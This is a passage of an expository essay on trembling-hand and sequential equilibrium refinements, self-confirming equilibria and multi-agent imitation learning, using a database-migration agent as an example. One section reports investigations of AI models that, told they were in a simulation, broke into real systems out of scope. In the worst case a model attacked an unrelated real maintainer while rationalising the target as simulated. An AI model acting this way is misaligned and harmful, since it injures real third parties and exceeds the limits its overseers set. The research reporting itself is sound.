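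Strictly, under Selten's definition the agent can also slip when choosing what to do in the damaged state M. Rare slips change each option's loss only slightly, so the ranking stays the same.

A learning agent can meet these conditions without anyone solving a game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) connects trembling-hand perfection with ε-greedy learning, in which an agent usually takes the action it rates highest but takes a random one with probability ε. Such an agent experiences the consequences of its mistakes during training, which steers it away from plans that work only if nobody makes a mistake. Hardware that sometimes executes the wrong action has a similar effect.

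The incentive to restore can be weak. At a slip rate of 0.01%, the migration agent reaches M in about one run in 500, and always pressing on scores only 0.019 worse per run than always restoring. An agent that learns by trial and error could complete thousands of runs before it noticed the difference. Raising the slip rate during training gives it more practice, but too high a rate trains the wrong behavior. At 20%, an agent that slips in the first nine steps does better to stop than to restore, because it would probably slip several more times before the end. If its slip rate fell to 1% in use, it would stop far too often.

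Selten also assumed that mistakes are independent, so one slip doesn't make the next more likely. The experiments on self-conditioning suggest this can be false for language models. If the first slip is extremely rare but raises the slip rate to 15% for the rest of the run, an agent that slips in the first six steps should stop instead of restoring a backup. Letting all slip rates go to zero together would hide this, because it would remove the later slips along with the first.

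### When the pattern of slips matters

If the agent sees the full state and can choose separately in each one, it hardly matters which slips are common and which are rare. Let C(s, a) be the expected loss from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and let d(s) be the probability of reaching s. In the migration, a run visits each state at most once because the state includes the step number. Switching from action a to action b in state s then changes the expected loss of a run by

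d(s) × [C(s, b) − C(s, a)].

The probability d(s) changes the size of the difference but not its sign, so the best action in s is the same whether the agent gets there once in a hundred runs or once in a million. The exception is that if two routes are equally good without slips, the agent should take the one on which it is less likely to slip later.

The pattern matters much more when one rule has to serve several states. Suppose the agent finds a table missing at step 5 and cannot tell whether it deleted the table by accident or a colleague deleted it on purpose. Restoring the table costs 1 after an accident and, say, 6 after a deliberate deletion, because it undoes the colleague's work. Stopping costs 3 in both cases, and pressing on costs 16. If p is the share of missing tables that the agent deleted itself, the expected loss from restoring is

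p × 1 + (1 − p) × 6 = 6 − 5p,

which is below 3 only if p is above 60%. If accidents are twice as common as deliberate deletions, restoring costs 2.67 on average and is the better choice. If they are half as common, it costs 4.33 and the agent should stop. Both events can become as rare as one likes without changing these figures, provided that their ratio stays the same. The assumed slips no longer just make the state reachable, since their relative frequencies now determine the answer.

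A limited policy can create the same problem even when the agent has all the information. A neural network that is too small to treat two kinds of damage differently has to respond to both in the same way, and the best response depends on how often each kind occurs in training.

### Where the losses come from

All these calculations require a table of losses, which correct demonstrations do not supply. If the loss from restoring a backup were 5 instead of 1, the agent should stop when it slips early in the run, yet the recorded migrations would look the same. Assuming that the experts had a sensible plan for M does not reveal the plan, because for each of the three options, some set of losses makes both that option and the demonstrated actions optimal. Trembles turn a known objective into a plan for unvisited states, so someone has to provide the objective or infer it from other evidence.

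The agent must also know what each action leads to. In Selten's game trees, an accidental move leads to the same point as a deliberate one. In practice the results can differ, which can mislead an agent that learns an action's consequences from its own slips. Suppose the company's software blocks any restore command that the agent has not announced in its log. The agent announces its deliberate commands but not its accidental ones. If it has only ever issued restore commands by accident, it has seen them all fail and may conclude that restoring never works. If it does, it won't try restoring on purpose, so it won't get the evidence that would correct the mistake.

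Decision theorists have a related worry about how an agent should evaluate an action it is certain not to take. If the agent estimates an action's value from the cases in which it takes that action, it has no cases to use. Random exploration supplies some, but *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a post on a forum about AI and rationality, describes a setting in which the agent can tell beforehand whether it is about to explore. When it knows that it isn't, the actions it would take only by exploring have probability zero again. One commenter called exploration "a hack" and argued that good decisions shouldn't require a trembling hand. The commenter thought a proper theory should instead use the uncertainty an agent naturally has about what it will do before it finishes thinking.

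Another commenter asked why, in that case, nearly all algorithms for the *multi-armed bandit* problem rely on exploration. In this problem, a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The reply was that trying a machine that looks worse can help in later rounds, whereas a one-off decision has no later rounds. This is a reason to explore to gather information, but it doesn't settle whether exploration gives the right value for a deliberate choice.

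For the migration agent, much of the difficulty goes away if its model treats announced and unannounced restore commands as different actions. Most software doesn't even need that distinction, because a database executes a command the same way whether or not the agent meant to send it. The agent also needs slips only to reach M. Once there, it can restore a backup on purpose, and engineers can let it practice on a deliberately damaged test copy.

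## What to believe on reaching a state that should not occur

Return to the missing table, which the agent may have deleted by mistake or its owner on purpose. Suppose now that ten of the 20 steps are left and that the migration can do without a table its owner no longer wants. Pressing on then does no harm after a deliberate deletion, but after a slip it spoils all ten remaining steps. Let p again be the probability that the agent slipped:

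| Action | Loss after a slip | Loss after a deliberate deletion | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the table | 1 | 10 | 10 − 9p |
| Stop and report | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Press on | 10 | 0 | 10p |

Pressing on is best when p is below 0.3, reporting is best when p is between 0.3 and 7/9 (about 0.78), and restoring is best when p is higher. These thresholds change during the run. With five steps left, pressing on after a slip would lose only 5, so it is the best choice up to p = 0.6. The agent needs a value for p to use any of these thresholds.

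### Zero divided by zero

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work back from an observation to its cause. Either event is certain to remove the table, so if we leave aside the chance that both happened, the rule gives

p = P(slip) / [P(slip) + P(deletion)].

In the demonstrated runs, nobody slips and owners leave their tables alone. An agent that assumes those runs show everything that can happen gives probability zero both to a slip and to an owner disturbing a table, so the formula becomes 0/0. Bayes' rule requires only that p times the probability of a missing table equal the probability of a slip. When both probabilities are zero, every p from 0 to 1 satisfies this.

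Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, dealt with the gap by making beliefs part of the solution. An *assessment* consists of a strategy for each player, written β, and a belief system μ, which gives a probability to each possible history at every information set, including those off the path. The beliefs must be *consistent* with the strategies. As Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, writes the condition, there must be a sequence of strategies β₁, β₂, … that approaches β, gives every action a positive probability, and satisfies

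μ(h) = lim Pₙ(h) / Σ Pₙ(h′)

for every history h. Here Pₙ(h) is the probability of h under βₙ, and the sum runs over all the histories in the same information set as h. A *sequential equilibrium* is a consistent assessment in which every player's strategy is also the best one available at each information set, given the beliefs there. The trembles serve only to produce beliefs. Selten's definition is slightly more demanding, because the strategies must be best responses while the trembles are still happening.

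Suppose the agent slips 1% of the time and owners delete a table 0.1% of the time. Then p, the probability that the agent slipped, is 0.01/0.011, or about 0.91, and the agent should restore the table. If the rates are reversed, p is about 0.09 and the agent should continue. Because p depends only on the ratio of the rates, it stays the same as both go to zero in proportion, so both beliefs are consistent, as is every other value of p. Equal rates give 0.5, which makes reporting best, and p approaches 1 if deletions become rare much faster than slips do. A sequential equilibrium can therefore prescribe any of the three actions, as long as the owner does best by leaving the table alone.

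Consistency does rule out some beliefs in more complicated cases. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2023) gives a five-player example, adapted here to this setting. Four colleagues each have access to the database, none of them is supposed to delete anything, and the agent learns that exactly two of them did. Consistency forbids the agent from believing that the culprits were either Ann and Bob or Carol and Dave, with a 50% chance of each. Consistent beliefs come from independent trembles, so if both of those pairs are plausible, then Ann and Carol, or some other mixed pair, must be plausible too. An agent that suspects one of two teams of acting together would violate consistency, although its suspicion may be sensible.

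Consistent beliefs cannot always be explained by a single alternative guess about the opponents' strategies. Kreps and Wilson had claimed that they always could, and *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) corrected the claim with a counterexample. As Milchtaich retells it, chance decides whether player 1 or player 3 moves before player 2, and both plan to quit as soon as they get a turn. Player 2 therefore moves only if one of them has failed to quit. The equilibrium requires player 2 to think that it could have been either of them, which means supposing that both depart from their plans. But one of the two still has to move after player 2, and the equilibrium also requires player 2 to expect that person to quit as planned.

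### Doing without a chosen belief

Milchtaich's main objection is that players in a sequential equilibrium must justify their strategies but not their off-path beliefs, which can be largely arbitrary. His first example has these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

| Player 1's action | Player 2 replies l | Player 2 replies r |
|---|---|---|
| Out | α, 2 | α, 2 |
| L | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

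Player 2 moves only if player 1 doesn't choose Out, and cannot tell whether player 1 chose L or R. Let α be 1. Out and r then form a sequential equilibrium, because player 2 may believe that player 1, having not chosen Out, chose R. If player 2 instead believed that player 1 had chosen L, l would be the better reply, and player 1 would do better by giving up the certain payoff of 1 from Out to get 2. Nothing in the game favors one belief over the other.

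An *agnostic sequential equilibrium* has to work under every consistent belief. To find these beliefs, Milchtaich looks for minimal sets of unplanned actions that could have led to the information set, which are sets that no longer suffice if one removes any action. Each set is one explanation of what happened, and the player's action must be best under all of them. Milchtaich proved that a set of strategies passes this test exactly when it is a sequential equilibrium with every consistent belief system. This is because any consistent belief is a weighted average of the minimal explanations, and an action that is best under each explanation is best under any average of them.

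The example has two minimal explanations, L and R. Reply r is best only under R, so "Out" and "r" together fail the test. If α is above 2, player 1 should choose Out whatever player 2 plans to do, but the game has no agnostic equilibrium because neither reply is best under both explanations. Milchtaich therefore lets the solution be a set of strategies, which he calls an *agnostic sequential polyequilibrium*. The set can fix player 1's choice of Out and leave player 2's reply open. It may exclude a strategy only if some strategy in the set does at least as well against everything the set allows, under every minimal explanation.

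The migration agent's missing table also has two minimal explanations. After a slip, restoring is best and continuing is worst. After a deletion, the order is reversed. Reporting comes second in both cases, so no alternative beats it in both. The agnostic approach therefore leaves all three actions open. It would still exclude an action such as waiting an hour before restoring, if the wait added 1 to the loss in both cases. The company's engineers need better information about the causes to determine which action is best, but an agent that finds a table missing has to choose an action in the meantime.

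Milchtaich's approach is more useful in games where the outcome depends on an arbitrary belief. In one of his examples, a dollar is equally likely to be in a blue box or a yellow one. Player 1 knows which and offers to sell the information to player 2, who may open one box. Guessing is worth 50 cents to player 2, so the information is worth another 50. Under *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a looser relative of sequential equilibrium, the price can be anything from 0 to 50 cents. For example, the price can be 10 cents if player 2 would take any other price as a sign that the dollar is in the blue box, refuse to pay, and open that box. In an agnostic polyequilibrium, only 50 cents is possible. If the expected price were 10 cents and player 1 asked for 20, the dollar might just as well be in the yellow box. Player 2 therefore can't rule out paying 20 cents, and if player 2 would pay it, player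 1 would do better by asking for it.

### Accident, purpose or fault

A player who reasons by *forward induction* treats a surprising move as a deliberate choice, rather than an accidental tremble, and infers what the other player hoped to gain. In another of Milchtaich's examples, player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 0, or go in. If player 1 goes in, both players choose between a good option and a bad one without seeing each other's choice. They get 1 each if both choose the good option, −1 each if both choose the bad one, and −2 or −3 each if they differ. In one equilibrium, player 1 stays out because both players plan to choose the bad option. If player 1 goes in anyway, the simplest explanation is a single departure from the plan, which means that player 1 will still choose the bad option. But player 1 would then lose at least 1, when staying out would have lost nothing. A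 player who went in on purpose must be aiming for the good option, so player 2 should choose it too.

The same reasoning can reject beliefs about who a player is. In the Beer-Quiche game, which Milchtaich takes from Cho and Kreps, player 1 is either weak or strong and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and player 2 then decides whether to start a duel. In one equilibrium, both types eat quiche because player 2 would assume a beer drinker is weak and fight. But the weak type already gets more from quiche than it could get from beer. Only the strong type could gain by switching, so player 2 has no good reason to treat beer as a sign of weakness, which rules out this equilibrium.

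Forward induction suggests that the owner deleted the missing table, because the owner might have had a reason to, whereas a slip serves no purpose. That inference would be unreliable if slips were ten times as common as deliberate deletions. Evidence about motives should adjust the odds implied by these rates rather than replace them. Suppose the slip rate is 1%, the deletion rate is 0.1%, and the agent finds a message in which the owner calls the table obsolete. If such a message is 20 times as likely after a deliberate deletion as after a slip, the odds shift from 10 to 1 in favor of a slip to 2 to 1 in favor of a deletion. The probability p of a slip is then 1/3, and the agent should report the missing table instead of restoring it.

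A player who has made one strange move may make another. Dilmé illustrates this concern with a game from a 1992 paper by Philip Reny. Player 1 can stop at once, which gives each player 2, or pass. Player 2 can then stop, which gives each player 1, or pass back, which lets player 1 choose between 3 each and 0 each. Two rational players would pass and collect 3 each. But suppose everyone expects player 1 to stop at once, and player 1 passes. A rational player with that plan would not have passed, so player 2 may doubt that player 1 will choose 3 over 0. If player 2 thinks the chance of player 1 choosing 3 is below one in three, stopping is the better choice for player 2, and player 1 was right to plan on stopping at the start.

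Sequential equilibrium excludes this outcome because it assumes that players act rationally even after their own mistakes. Reny's *weakly sequential equilibrium* allows it, since it requires a player to act optimally only at information sets that the player's own strategy doesn't rule out. Dilmé proved that weakly sequential equilibrium predicts the same outcomes as a model in which each player has a small chance of being irrational from the start, instead of a separate chance of making a mistake at each move.

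A colleague who watches the agent delete a table faces Reny's problem. If slips are independent, the agent is still 99% reliable at the next step, and the colleague can let it restore the table. If the agent deleted the table because it misread its instructions, it may get the restoration wrong as well. In the experiments on self-conditioning, a history of errors made further errors more likely, so the colleague has some reason to worry.

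### Small doubts about the game itself

All these arguments assume the payoffs are known. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, asked what happens if the players are slightly unsure of them. Their argument applies to the empty threat from the previous section, in which the agent plans to wipe the database if a colleague locks a table. Suppose there is a tiny chance that an intruder is copying the customer records, and that wiping the database is the agent's best move if so. Only the colleague would know about the intruder, and would then lock a table whatever the agent planned to do. Without an intruder, the threat keeps the colleague from locking anything. A lock therefore occurs only when there is an intruder, so the agent is right to wipe the database when it sees a lock, however small the prior chance of an intruder.

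A doubt too small to matter in normal play can thus determine what a player should do after a surprise. Fudenberg and colleagues call an equilibrium *strict* if each player's strategy is the only best response to the others, ignoring differences that could never affect anyone's payoff. They hesitate to reject an equilibrium if strict equilibria of slightly different games come arbitrarily close to it. If players may know something about one another's payoffs, as the colleague does here, every Nash equilibrium without randomization passes this test, so refinements reject none of them.

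The test rules out more equilibria if each player's private information concerns only that player's own payoffs and is independent of what the others know. The agent would then learn nothing from a lock about its own reasons for wiping the database, and the threat would again not be credible. Some equilibria that are not subgame perfect still pass the test. How much a refinement can rule out depends on which kinds of doubt one is willing to dismiss, and a recording of normal play contains no evidence about which ones to dismiss.

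### False beliefs that experience leaves alone

Experience may not correct a wrong belief about a state that is never reached. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) explain why in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player responds optimally to beliefs that are correct about everything that happens on the path of play but can be wrong about what would happen elsewhere. If players learn only from the moves they see, they never receive the evidence that would correct those beliefs.

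The result need not even be a Nash equilibrium. Their three-player example fits a dispute over the migration. The agent and a colleague can each appeal to an administrator, who would have to rule for one of them without knowing who had appealed. Each expects the ruling to favor the other, so neither appeals. At least one of them is wrong, but neither finds out because the administrator never rules. Nash equilibrium excludes this case because it requires both to respond to the same strategy, the administrator's actual one.

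Dekel and colleagues then let players use what they know about each other's payoffs. If both know that the administrator would prefer to rule for the agent no matter who appealed, the agent will appeal and the standoff ends. If the administrator's best ruling depends on who appealed, the standoff can continue, because the agent and the colleague may disagree about whom the administrator would suspect. Knowledge of payoffs also stops being useful once a player departs from the expected path, because Dekel and colleagues assume, much as Reny does, that the others will then wonder whether they were right about that player's payoffs.

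Correct demonstrations give a learner accurate evidence about the states they visit and none about other states. Reaching one of those other states doesn't always supply the missing evidence. If an agent wrongly believes that owners never delete tables and restores every table that goes missing, its records will show a series of mistakes that it repaired, unless an owner complains. Reporting a missing table instead of restoring it would reveal why it was missing.

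### Language models in a situation they were told to rule out

An agent that gives a possibility zero probability cannot learn that it is true, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, and any multiple of zero is zero. Even a small positive prior avoids this. Suppose an agent is told in its instructions that it is in a simulation, and it gives a one in a thousand chance that this is false. It then meets independent clues, each twice as likely in the real world as in a simulation. The probability that the instructions are false passes 50% after 10 clues and reaches 99.9% after 20.

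Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models faced this kind of choice during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into real systems. One model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Another concluded that it was looking at a replica of the whole internet, then realized its mistake and stopped.

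The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which had plenty of clues that it was acting on a real system. Investigators showed each piece of output from the incident separately to copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such signs in about 1% of its actions. Otherwise, it attributed them to the simulation or ignored the question. Shortly after settling on a harmful plan, it would acknowledge in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. Much later in the run, that share was close to zero, although the evidence had grown.

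The model's behavior did not improve when it described its surroundings more accurately. The investigators reran the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as before. A similar change in p would switch the migration agent from pressing on to restoring. Only an explicit statement that the system was live and not a replica stopped the model from carrying out its original plan, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

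The model's own recent activity seems to have played a part. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's turns separated them. Anthropic warns that the wording of questions affected the answers and that other language models did much of the grading, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages. The company also withdrew its earlier statement that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

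A separate incident occurred in July 2026 during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The tests allowed internet access by design, and Mythos 5 acted beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to attack the maintainer of a real software project, who had no connection to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

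Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation. They stopped it just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. With about four additions, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

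Mythos 5 also misjudged evidence. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so finding it should barely have changed the odds. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which is hard to explain as random error.

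One weakness of the replays is that they really were simulations, so a model that said so was right and may behave differently when the stakes are real. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognized the simulation too often. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5, the only model that did not attack, did better partly because it noticed that someone might be testing it. But Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated during the original incident, when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model says it knows it is in a test.

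## When other agents can choose which states are reached

A migration agent that always stops after damage loses 0.55 per run on average if only its own slips damage tables. If a colleague who wants to block the migration damages a table at the start of every run, the average loss rises to 3. Training the agent to slip less often would not reduce that loss. The experts would have restored the table at once, so the colleague had little to gain from damaging one while they were recording demonstrations.

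Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) connected imitation learning with this kind of off-path play in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*. They proved that a learner can copy an expert perfectly in every state the expert visits and still give other agents a strong reason to depart from the demonstrated behavior.

### Obedient and strategic drivers

Their example is a navigation app that recommends routes to many drivers. The app is a *mediator*, which means that at each step it privately recommends an action to each agent without knowing what the agents want. The expert is an older version of the app, and the learner is a new version trained on the old one's recommendations.

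Let J_i(σ) be the total reward that driver i can expect when everyone follows mediator σ. If all drivers obey, a natural measure of the new version is the *value gap*,

max over i of [J_i(expert) − J_i(learner)],

which is the most that any driver loses by the change. But a busy driver may ignore a recommendation to take a long route. A *deviation*, φ, is a rule that replaces some recommended actions with others. The *regret* of a mediator is the most that any one driver could gain by deviating while everyone else obeys:

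R(σ) = max over i and φ of [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ)].

The *regret gap* is the learner's regret minus the expert's, R(learner) − R(expert). If a mediator's regret is zero, its recommendations form a *correlated equilibrium*, in which nobody gains by disobeying as long as the others obey. A traffic light is a familiar example.

Suppose both versions of the app send a driver along a main road, which takes 30 minutes. A side street rejoins the main road further on. Under the old version, the other cars stay on the main road, so a driver who tries the side street waits at the junction and takes 35 minutes. Nobody tries it, so the new version's training data contain no such case. If a driver does try it under the new version, the app happens to direct the other cars away from the junction, and the trip takes 20 minutes. The value gap is zero because obedient drivers take 30 minutes under both versions.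 The regret gap is 10 minutes because disobeying saves 10 minutes under the new version and nothing under the old one.

Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three parts. Counting each minute as a loss of 1, the side street gives these figures:

| Part of the gain | Formula | Side street |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the versions after the deviation | J_i(learner, φ) − J_i(expert, φ) | 15 |
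| Gain from deviating under the expert | J_i(expert, φ) − J_i(expert) | −5 |
| Difference between the versions if everyone obeys | J_i(expert) − J_i(learner) | 0 |
| Total gain from deviating under the learner | J_i(learner, φ) − J_i(learner) | 10 |

Ordinary imitation reduces the difference between the versions when everyone obeys. The learner can't change the gain from deviating under the expert, so it inherits any weakness the expert had. The difference after the deviation depends on what each version recommends in states that obedient drivers never reach, so the demonstrations contain no information about it.

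With only one agent, the value gap and the regret gap are equal. No other agent can react, so a deviation is just another policy, and the best deviation earns the same reward whichever mediator the agent started from. That reward therefore cancels out of the regret gap.

A small regret gap doesn't guarantee good results either. A game can have two equilibria, one better for everyone than the other. If the expert leads the agents to the better one and the learner leads them to the worse one, both have zero regret, so the regret gap is zero, but the value gap is positive.

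### A perfect copy with a large regret gap

Tang and colleagues constructed a game to show how far the two measures can diverge. The game lasts H steps and has two agents, each with three actions, that always receive the same reward. It has an upper path, which gives a reward of 1 per step from the third step onwards, and a lower path, which gives no reward.

1. At the start, the expert and the learner both recommend action 1 to both agents, which leads to the lower path.
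2. If agent 1 plays action 2 instead, the game moves to a junction that no demonstration visits.
3. At the junction, the expert would recommend action 3 to both agents. As long as agent 2 obeys, agent 1 cannot reach the upper path, so it gains nothing by deviating.
4. The learner recommends action 1 to both agents at the junction. If agent 1 plays action 2 again while agent 2 obeys, they reach the upper path and collect 1 at each of the remaining H − 2 steps.

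The expert's regret is zero and the learner's is H − 2, or 18 in a game of 20 steps. Yet when both agents obey, the learner visits the same states as the expert and recommends the same actions in them, with the same frequencies.

Even unlimited demonstrations cannot close this gap, because none of them reaches the junction. For a single agent, such an omission is harmless as long as the agent makes no mistakes and nothing disturbs it. Here the learner makes no mistakes on the demonstrated path, but the omission still matters because agent 1 goes to the junction on purpose.

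Both agents benefit from the deviation in this game, so the regret gap measures the incentive to disobey rather than any harm. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) presents a game with a similar gap that is *zero-sum*, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The gap persists there even if the learner has unlimited demonstrations and knows where every action leads. In Tang and colleagues' game, knowing where every action leads would have let a learner steer the agents back to states that the expert visits.

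### Reweighting the data or asking the expert

Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms for closing the gap. The bounds for both depend on the recoverability u, which in this setting limits how much an agent can gain or lose from a one-step departure from the recommendations if the expert's recommendations apply afterwards.

The first algorithm, MALICE, requires *coverage*, which means that every state makes up at least a share β > 0 of the expert's visits. Under this condition, behavior cloning already has a regret gap bound of order εuH/β, where ε is its average error on the demonstrated states. The bound is weak when some states are rare. With ε at 0.01, u at 1, H at 20 and β at 0.001, it is about 200, although the largest possible gain over 20 steps is 40 when rewards are between −1 and 1. Inferring rewards from the demonstrations and practicing in the environment gives a bound of the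 same order. The learner finds out through practice where actions lead, but not what the expert would recommend in those states.

MALICE removes the factor 1/β by giving more weight to demonstrations from states that a deviating agent would reach:

1. Start with any mediator policy.
2. For each agent and each possible deviation, run the current policy with that deviation and record the states that result.
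3. Weight each demonstrated state by its frequency under the deviation divided by its frequency in the demonstrations.
4. Calculate the weighted imitation error for each deviation and take the largest.
5. Choose a new policy with a low total error over all the rounds so far, and repeat from step 2.
6. Keep the policy that does best on separate validation data.

If the final policy's weighted error is ε, its regret gap is at most of order εuH. But a small weighted error is harder to achieve when some states are rare in the demonstrations. Suppose a colleague damaged a table in one recorded migration in 1,000, and a hostile colleague would do so every time. Each recorded response to the damage then gets a weight of 1,000, and even 5,000 demonstrations contain only about five such responses to copy. If no recorded run contains a damaged table, the weight is infinite and the method fails.

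The second algorithm, BLADES, needs an expert who can answer questions. It extends DAgger to the states that the learner reaches when an agent deviates. The learner starts with behavior cloning. In each round, it runs its current policy under every deviation, asks the expert what to recommend in the resulting states, and trains on all the answers collected so far. The bound is again of order εuH, but it requires no coverage condition.

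For the migration, a small version of BLADES would have a tester play the hostile colleague on a copy of the database while a database administrator explained how to respond to each attack. This requires the administrator's time, a copy that can be attacked safely, and a tester who thinks of the right attacks. MALICE saves the administrator's time, but the old recordings must already contain every kind of attack, and the company still has to simulate the attacks to calculate the weights.

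Trying every deviation is impossible in all but tiny problems. An agent with 20 states and two actions has 40 combinations of state and recommendation, which allow more than a trillion deviations. A designer can list a few plausible ones, but the guarantee then covers only those. Tang and colleagues describe both algorithms as idealized and leave practical versions to later work.

### How much coverage, and how many questions

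Requiring the expert to visit every state is stricter than necessary, because reaching some states would not help a player who deviates. Later work mostly studies two-player zero-sum games in which the experts play a Nash equilibrium, and measures success by the *Nash gap*, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response to the other's learned policy.

Freihaut and colleagues' first paper replaced full coverage with a ratio comparing how often a best response would visit a state with how often the demonstrations do. They also proved that no method can learn an equilibrium in every game from recordings alone if the recordings miss states that a best response to the expert could reach.

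Covering those states is still not enough. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a three-state game in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*. Player 2 first chooses between a state where nothing is at stake and one where the players play a version of matching pennies. Each player picks one of two options, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. The payoffs favor player 1, so player 2 has good reason to avoid this state when player 1 is an expert. The demonstrations therefore never show how player 1 should play there. A learner that has copied player 1 may play it badly, and player 2 then benefits from going there. Opponents have beaten strong Go programs in a similar way, with moves that would fail against a competent human.

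The necessary coverage measure is therefore C_max, the largest such ratio when the opponent may play a best response to any policy, not just to the expert's. Freihaut and colleagues proved that in the worst case a learner needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² demonstrations to reduce the Nash gap to ε. If an opponent can always force a state that appears in one demonstration in 1,000, C_max is at least 1,000. If the state never appears, C_max is infinite. The number of demonstrations behavior cloning needs also grows as 1/ε², so no other method using the same demonstrations could improve on that rate.

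A learner that can question the expert avoids C_max altogether. The two papers by Freihaut and colleagues propose three algorithms for this, which differ mainly in how the number of questions grows as the target gap ε shrinks:

| Algorithm | Number of questions grows as | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| MURMAIL | 1/ε⁸ | 256 times as many |
| MAIL-BRO | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times as many |
| MAIL-WARM | 1/ε² | 4 times as many |

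MAIL-BRO also needs a separate procedure that finds a best response to any given policy. MURMAIL replaces the best response with an opponent that seeks out states where the learner and the expert disagree. MAIL-WARM, from the second paper, first explores by keeping one player on the expert's policy and training the other to reach each state at each step, ignoring the game's rewards. It then uses these exploring policies to collect the expert's responses across the whole game, swaps the players' roles and repeats. Finally, it runs ordinary behavior cloning on the new data. No method can improve on its 1/ε² rate, but its bound also includes a factor of H⁷, or 1.28 billion for a run of 20 steps. The bound therefore shows how the amount of data needed grows, but it is too large to help decide how much to collect.

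The experiments needed far fewer questions. In a game where two players race to a corner of a three-by-three grid, the Nash gap of behavior cloning stayed roughly constant regardless of the number of demonstrations. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both reduced the gap with more questions, and MAIL-WARM needed many fewer.

Similarity between states can sometimes make up for missing coverage. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes each state and action by a list of features, so that a learner can apply what it knows about one state to another with similar features. On the same grid, behavior cloning failed when it treated every state separately, and also when it used features based on the players' relative positions, even though with those features it fitted the demonstrations perfectly. With features from a simple neural network,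 its Nash gap fell to zero. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that good features are hard to find and depend on the task. A designer who has only the demonstrations cannot tell from a perfect fit whether the features are good.

They also developed an algorithm in which the number of questions depends on the number of features instead of the number of states, and adapted it to neural networks. They tested the adapted version on Connect4, a board game in which the first player can always force a win. The learner played first, and a perfect solver answered its questions. Against the most error-prone opponent, it won 97% of its games, compared with 54% for behavior cloning. But the learner was still easy to exploit. Against an opponent that approximated a best response to each learner, it won only 21% of its games, though behavior cloning won none.

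Plain behavior cloning is enough in some games. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that when the experts' strategies are *dominant*, meaning that each is a best response to anything the other players do, the Nash gap shrinks in proportion to the cloning error. If a company lets only the agent change the tables during a migration, colleagues' plans no longer affect what the agent should do, and good demonstrations become much more useful. Without such a condition, a low imitation error is weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit. The paper also proves that even calculating the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem with no known fast solution in general.

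### When the designer controls only one agent

Most designers don't coordinate groups of drivers or train both sides of a game, but the regret gap still matters to them if other people can influence which states the system reaches, learn how it behaves there, and gain from that behavior. A hostile colleague meets all three conditions, and so might a customer who discovers which complaint makes a service agent issue a refund. If the only threat is a failing disk, the designer can estimate how often it fails and treat the task as a single-agent problem.

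The states a policy reaches also depend on how many agents use it. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) studies games with so many players that each responds only to the behavior of the crowd. It treats a single learner among experts separately from a whole population that uses the learned policy. One car with a copied driving policy mostly meets the same traffic the expert met. But if every car uses the policy, the traffic changes, and a driver may find new ways to take advantage of it.

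A designer who controls only one system also cannot follow the training procedures above exactly, because they require control over every player. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, object that such control is unrealistic when some of the other players are adversaries. They study a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The leader knows its own rewards but must infer the follower's from the follower's behavior.

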